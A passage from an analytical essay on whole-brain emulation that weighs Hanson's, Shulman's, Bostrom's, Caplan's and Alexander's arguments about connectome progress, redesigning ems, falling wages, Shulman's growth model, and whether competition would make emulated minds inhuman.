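| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | Whole-brain models that predict feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | Patches of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Test runs at close to full scale with simplified neurons |

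Researchers have not finished emulating even the worm, although they published its first connectome in 1986. No team has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best recordings in worms cover about half. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. They also say that no one has solved the problem of inferring what neurons do from their structure, which matters a great deal for Bostrom's forecast.

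### Would the builders learn enough to redesign it?

Bostrom expected the knowledge needed for emulation to spill over into AI. The same argument applies to redesign. If people had to understand the mind to copy it, they would know how to change it by the time they had an emulation. How much they learned would depend on how they built the emulation.

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for emulation describes copying the brain at a low level, which would require a detailed record of its parts and the local rules by which they change from moment to moment. If that's enough, builders could make the first em without understanding how it works, as Hanson expects. Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist who works on mapping and preserving brains, thinks emulation would rely heavily on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce abilities such as memory and attention. Builders would then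 already have a good idea of what the major parts do, and could start redesigning them or borrowing from them. Hayworth's view favours Bostrom's forecast.

The fly evidence supports the roadmap at first. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same rule and included no theory of feeding, yet the simulated feeding circuit worked. Making the simulation more faithful has taken more knowledge. Minnick's team could tell that their simulated escape pathway lacked an electrical connection because biologists already knew the pathway's function and which neurons it should activate. A human em that woke up confused would present the same problem on a far larger scale. Its builders would have to find the errors among a great many details, and knowing what each region normally does would help enormously.

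Much of what emulation researchers learned would still be about cells. Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to study small animals until they can predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply those rules to mammals. An engineer could know all of that and still not know which connections to change to make somebody a better lawyer. Trained neural networks are opaque in the same way. Emulation research would therefore probably produce better tweaks and some ideas for AI first, and redesign later, after people had experimented on working emulations.

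Emulation research has started to spill over into AI, but only a little. Cho's team used a connectome to do arithmetic within weeks of the September announcement, but ordinary AI systems do arithmetic far better. Bostrom was right that capable AI would come before faithful emulation, and that AI mostly didn't come from emulation research.

### AI came first

As of late 2026, general AI systems do a great deal of skilled work, and nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, let alone a human one. Hanson's premise that emulations would arrive while other AI was still weak has failed, unless AI somehow becomes weak again.

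Having capable AI first makes redesign easier in one way. AI has already helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 per neuron, a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion. Later systems could help analyse a finished em by running silencing experiments continuously, proposing theories of what each circuit does, and suggesting sets of changes that blind search would never find. Such help could loosen Hanson's limit on tweaks.

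Capable AI also removes much of the reason to use ems. According to the web summary, a human-scale simulation would need one to three petabytes of memory. The chip that Zanichelli and colleagues use as an example holds 288 gigabytes, so one em would occupy between about 3,500 and 10,000 chips. An employer could run a large number of AI workers on the same hardware. Simulating a mammal's brain even in real time also strains today's machines. Without Hanson's thousandfold speed-up, the search for 1% improvements would take a thousand ems nearly two years instead of sixteen hours.

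If employers don't want ems, Shulman's mechanism also weakens, since lineages would no longer have to accept risky alterations to pay for their hardware. The remaining customers might be people who want to survive as themselves or keep a relative, and who would have good reason to refuse a redesign. The 2026 analysis that expects purpose-built AI to outcompete ems similarly argues that the case for running an em has to rest on needing a particular human. It also doubts that augmented ems would be a good route to superintelligence, because slight chemical changes already alter personality, and engineers would find a much larger change harder to interpret in a brain than in a system they had designed.

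Engineers built capable AI by training new networks, so their success doesn't show that they, or the AI, understand the brain well enough to redesign it. Hanson could be wrong about which technology comes first and still be right that the brain's code is tangled and hard to redesign. A very capable AI might be able to separate the brain into usable parts, or every large improvement might require so many coordinated changes that building a new mind would be easier.

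## Economic arguments about how far and how fast emulations would change

Finding a workable change to an em costs money, and the change matters only if it spreads. Hanson, Shulman and Bostrom all describe fiercely competitive em economies, but they disagree about how competition would affect the ems' minds. Their arguments depend on ems being worth employing, which capable AI has put in doubt.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

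A human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train, so programmers can stay scarce and well paid for a long time. An em can be copied about as quickly as any other very large file. Suppose a programmer em earns $50 an hour and its computer rents for $10. Anyone with the right to copy it can make another and gain up to $40 an hour. Each copy adds to the supply of programming, which lowers the wage, and to the demand for computers, which raises the rent. Copying continues until the wage no longer exceeds the rent. Shulman describes the result as a wage that just covers an em's hardware, bandwidth and other running costs.

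Hanson has made this argument since 1994, in an essay that KurzweilAI republished as *If Uploads Come First* (2001). He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell. Bostrom predicted the same wage by considering population growth. Copies need no childhood, so the number of ems could double in days, and a welfare scheme that guaranteed each new em an income would soon go bankrupt. *Superintelligence 17*, part of the online notes on Bostrom's book, mentions that requiring parents to provide for their copies out of their own money would avoid this particular problem.

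At such wages, small differences in productivity determine which ems survive. Suppose two lineages of ems do the same job, and each earns just enough to rent its hardware at $10 an hour. One finds a tweak that raises its output by 5%, so it can afford $10.50. As it makes more copies, the rent rises towards that figure, and the other lineage can no longer afford it. A human worker who is 5% more productive might get a raise, but can't be copied to fill every job in the industry.

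A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em* argued that if researchers found a way to run an em on 10% less processing power, they could license it for 5% of the em's wages and collect that share from a whole industry. But they would also have to stop other people from copying the improvement. Shulman points out that an improved em that copied itself without limit would drive down its own wage, and its developers would capture little of the benefit. Piracy would have the same effect. Competition that spreads one improvement can therefore leave little money for research into the next.

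### Shulman's growth model

Shulman's *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* contains a simple model of how fast a project could improve its emulation software if ems did the research. It uses three quantities:

- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent improving the design.
- *h* is the amount of computing hardware the project has.
- *e* is efficiency, the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

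The number of researchers at work is *h* times *e*, and each adds one researcher-year of knowledge per year. Efficiency depends on what the project has learned, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s).

Shulman holds *h* fixed in the short run. As knowledge grows, ems need less computing power, so the same hardware can run more researchers, who together add knowledge faster. The speed of this feedback loop depends on how much each addition to knowledge raises efficiency.

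The figures below are illustrative. They assume that the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge, the work of a thousand people over ten years, and that its ems think at human speed.

| How efficiency responds to knowledge | Starting with 1,000 emulated researchers | Starting with 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to knowledge | Knowledge doubles in about 6.9 years | Knowledge doubles in about 2.5 days |
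| As the square root of knowledge | Efficiency rises 5% in the first year | Efficiency rises about 51-fold in the first year |
| Doubles with each tenfold rise in knowledge | Efficiency rises 3% in the first year | Efficiency rises about sixfold in the first year |

In the first row, a thousand researchers add a tenth of the existing stock of knowledge per year, and a million add a hundred times the stock. Growth is exponential in both cases, and the extra hardware only shortens the doubling time. That rule can't hold for long, because doubling every 2.5 days for a year would multiply knowledge by more than 10^43. Under the square-root rule, the million researchers double their efficiency in about a week, but the next doubling takes two weeks and the one after that a month.

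Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In *Emulations Go Foom*, the post that prompted Shulman's model, Hanson (2008) expected engineers to find "several orders of magnitude" of efficiency easily, after which further gains would quickly get hard to find. On that view, *e* climbs steeply and then flattens. Hanson and Shulman could disagree completely about the following year even if they agreed about the first few weeks.

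Engineers could also raise efficiency, *e*, without changing how an em thinks, by leaving out chemical detail that turns out not to affect behaviour. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Shulman wrote his later paper, argued that any technology able to make ems a thousand times more efficient without driving them insane would also be powerful enough to upgrade them. Hanson replied that he meant gains relative to a first emulation, which would probably include far more detail than it needed.

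Hanson's answer seems right for the early savings, because engineers who remove unnecessary detail need only confirm that the result still matches the original em. Once that detail is gone, further savings would require changing how the brain itself computes, and Yudkowsky's objection becomes stronger.

The model also leaves out the time experiments take. If each new version of the software has to run for a month before anyone trusts it with a mind, a project working at human speed can't use a new version every 2.5 days. Running the test a thousand times faster cuts the month to about 43 minutes, but it takes at least a thousand times as much hardware during the test, and the model assumes the researchers are already using all the hardware. A million copies of one engineer may also keep having the same ideas.

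A project would need enormous amounts of hardware to start with a million emulated researchers. Shulman suggested that a government could hand over much of its country's server capacity, or that a firm could quietly sell games and music made by fast ems. Hanson thought Shulman misunderstood the economics, because a firm that uses its own ems for research gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so they aren't cheap. Shulman answered that a firm with sole knowledge of the design would get a far higher return on research than its rivals, and would lose that advantage by selling the technology. His answer works only while the firm keeps the design secret. Hanson expected leaks, and found it hard to see how a leading project could be much more than a year ahead.

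Over a longer period, *h* depends on how fast people or robots can build computers. Hanson assumes an em economy that doubles every month, and points out that 3D printers can already print about half of their own parts in three days. His colleague Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) called this Hanson's "single craziest claim" and said that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to scarce natural resources, would slow such growth. Hanson replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps to farming and industry. Those jumps show that bottlenecks can be overcome, but farming and industrial economies took far longer than a month to double. If Caplan is right, research on ems' minds could still move quickly on existing hardware, but a winning design would take much longer to spread through the economy.

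### Superorganisms and risky changes

People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. In his paper on superorganisms, Shulman argues that an em's owner could avoid this by saving the em at its most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. For longer jobs, the owner could let the em learn what it needed and then save a new starting point. An em that cared about its own survival would object to being deleted, so lineages that accept deletion would have a large advantage in a market where even a small advantage can be decisive.

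The same willingness would help with copy-and-test search, and any discovery that worked only on the lineage that made it would increase that lineage's lead. Shulman expected this competition to force risky alterations on everyone. A cautious lineage might go broke before anyone found out whether its caution was justified. A national ban might also fail, because a country that allowed such experiments could outgrow its neighbours within months.

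This argument explains why people would take risks, but it doesn't show that useful alterations exist. Competition would also eliminate changes that made workers obviously unreliable. The changes most likely to last would be those whose harm appeared slowly or fell on someone other than the employer.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that ems would need shared values to get most of these benefits. An em could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer pay its way. Lineages would need property rights anyway to protect themselves from one another, and extending them to each lineage's members would cost little. Keeping values uniform across a large group would be expensive because its parts have to adapt to different circumstances. Hanson observed that people share values more closely within a firm than across a nation.

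He also thought a lineage that kept returning to one template would innovate less. The copy that performs best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist. Shulman's lineage could keep several templates, one for each trade, but then it would have to stop their values from drifting apart. Hanson expected ems trained for the same work to coordinate somewhat better than today's workers, but saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

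Hanson's reply works better against superorganisms than against risky experiments, because an em that can agree in advance to a short life can also agree to be a test subject. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* argued that some people facing starvation would consent to extensive changes to their minds in return for very small assurances. If so, Hanson's contracts could provide subjects for Shulman's search without any superorganism.

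### Could tweaks alone make ems inhuman?

In his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander accepts Hanson's premise that engineers could make only small changes to emulations. He considers three such changes, and thinks changes of this size would be enough to destroy most of what people value in a human life.

The first tweak is a stimulant, which would be safer for an em because it has no heart or liver to damage. Alexander imagines an em that drafts contracts but begins to wonder about philosophy, so its employer raises the dose. The second is suppressing sexual desire, which he expects employers to do almost immediately because the antidepressant Paxil can already do it at a high enough dose. The third is control of the brain's reward system. An em that could reward itself at will would have no use for leisure, and an employer who controlled the rewards could make the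 em want nothing except its work.

Alexander concludes that ems would become "effectively inhuman" and would not fall in love. They would still have memory, attention, drives and reasoning, connected as they are in a human brain. But setting a drive permanently to zero has much the same effect on behaviour as removing it. A few simple changes could therefore alter how an em lives more than a complicated redesign of its memory would.

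Hanson replied that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on their motivation. A wandering mind may notice a problem or an opportunity that a focused one would miss. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics, and love and sex can help form those relationships. Hanson added that Alexander, who combined a demanding medical job with writing frequent long essays, was the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy more or less unchanged.

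The point about breaks is weaker for ems than for humans. According to Hanson's own book, as quoted in the review, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% per minute and rest restores it at 1% per minute. At those rates, a person who works for an hour and then rests for six minutes does about as much in those 66 minutes as a fully rested person would in 58. Ems would still need breaks, but an employer could avoid paying for nearly all of them by starting a rested copy each hour. This would get about 10% more work from the same computing time, if the copies could hand over their work without any loss.

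Office politics is also doubtful evidence. A worker who is good at it may win a promotion over a colleague without increasing the firm's output. An employer who could choose every worker's personality might prefer a staff less given to office politics. Bostrom makes a related argument about art, humour and other displays, which may have evolved partly because they advertise qualities that are hard to see directly. He suggests that future minds could hire auditors to inspect those qualities instead.

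Hanson is more convincing about wandering minds and work that depends on trust. An employer can't list in advance the problems an inventor or a manager should notice, and suppressing every stray thought would suppress some valuable ones. Alexander's future seems more likely for short, well-defined jobs such as drafting routine contracts. The drug trials also give little reason to expect that stronger stimulants would make able people better at difficult work. Reward control is harder to dismiss, because it could change what an em wants without making it smarter.

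### Choosing whom to copy

Caplan thinks employers could get much the same workforce without editing anyone as they could by editing. Hanson expects companies to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group of people. At Econlib, Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose "humble workaholics with minimal personal life" who serve their employers without complaint. In another Econlib (2016) post, he suggested that employers could make a few dozen copies of a candidate and give them life-or-death incentives to see how much the candidate could do. He compared the result to the genetically engineered slaves of science fiction, and wrote in an Econlib (2016) exchange that emulation would be a faster way to get them.

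By a rough calculation, selecting whom to scan could achieve much more than brain stimulation has. If a trait follows a bell curve, the most extreme person in a billion is about six standard deviations from the average, while the brain-stimulation studies found gains of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. An employer who wanted three unrelated traits could look for somebody who was one in a thousand on each, or about three standard deviations from the average. Real traits may not follow a bell curve that far out, and may conflict with one another. The employer would also have to find people who agree to a scan, and volunteers would want to know how their copies would live. Hanson notes in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain.

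Hanson's main objection is that the most useful people aren't especially docile. On Overcoming Bias, he gave the example of the best-paid actors, musicians, athletes and writers, who aren't known for meekness even though a few of them can supply the whole world and employers can recruit them from anywhere. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he added that no article he had read on productivity suggested that "robot-like" workers were best at modern jobs.

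Stars are an imperfect comparison, because audiences pay partly for their personalities and because stars can refuse a bad offer. Caplan argued that the research Hanson relied on also mostly studied workers who were free to quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Hanson answered that threats don't motivate the world's most productive people, and that creative work needs other incentives. The Soviet bomb shows that frightened people can do difficult science, but one successful weapons programme is weak evidence about what would work for an entire economy.

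Docility also saves employers less than Caplan suggests if wages have already fallen to the cost of hardware, because a demanding em can't hold out for higher pay when a copy of someone else will do the job. A docile em would still need less supervision and might be less likely to rebel. Caplan concludes in an Econlib summary that ems would differ only modestly from other AI. However, selection couldn't create a kind of mind that no human had ever had. An economy full of obedient workaholics might look inhuman even though every worker had an ordinary human brain.

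### Outsourcing parts of a mind

In a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", competition changes ems in ways that go beyond both selection and tweaks. Neuroscientists gradually learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. The market favours parts that follow a common standard because they work together more easily. Ems then rent arithmetic modules instead of knowing arithmetic themselves, and go on to rent modules for language and even for decisions about their own lives. More efficient ems eventually displace those that prefer to think for themselves.

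An em that sends its accounts to a specialist has changed no more than a person who hires an accountant. Its mind changes only if somebody removes its own ability to do arithmetic, perhaps to save on hardware that the em has to pay for. If that ability used 1% of the hardware and could be removed without damaging the rest of the mind, removing it would give the em a small advantage that could be enough to displace its rivals. But the brain may use the same circuits for many things. When a commenter at Econlib proposed keeping an em's intellect and deleting its self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part that could be removed with the rest still working.

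Bostrom also thought that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and that both might have to fit the part that makes decisions. Minds of roughly human size could then remain the most efficient arrangement. He found no strong reason to expect this, because human minds may be the best design only for biological brains. Software can copy parts freely and send far more information between them than can pass between separate brains. He worried that the resulting economy might contain extremely capable systems and nobody conscious to benefit from them. In 2014, according to *Superintelligence 18*, he still treated both outsourcing and the loss of consciousness as long-run possibilities.

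Competition could produce the workforce Caplan describes from the first scans, and the one Alexander describes as soon as a few tweaks worked. Bostrom's scenario couldn't happen until someone learned to separate a mind into parts that work with parts of other minds. Low wages would give people a strong reason to try, but they wouldn't make the brain any easier to take apart.
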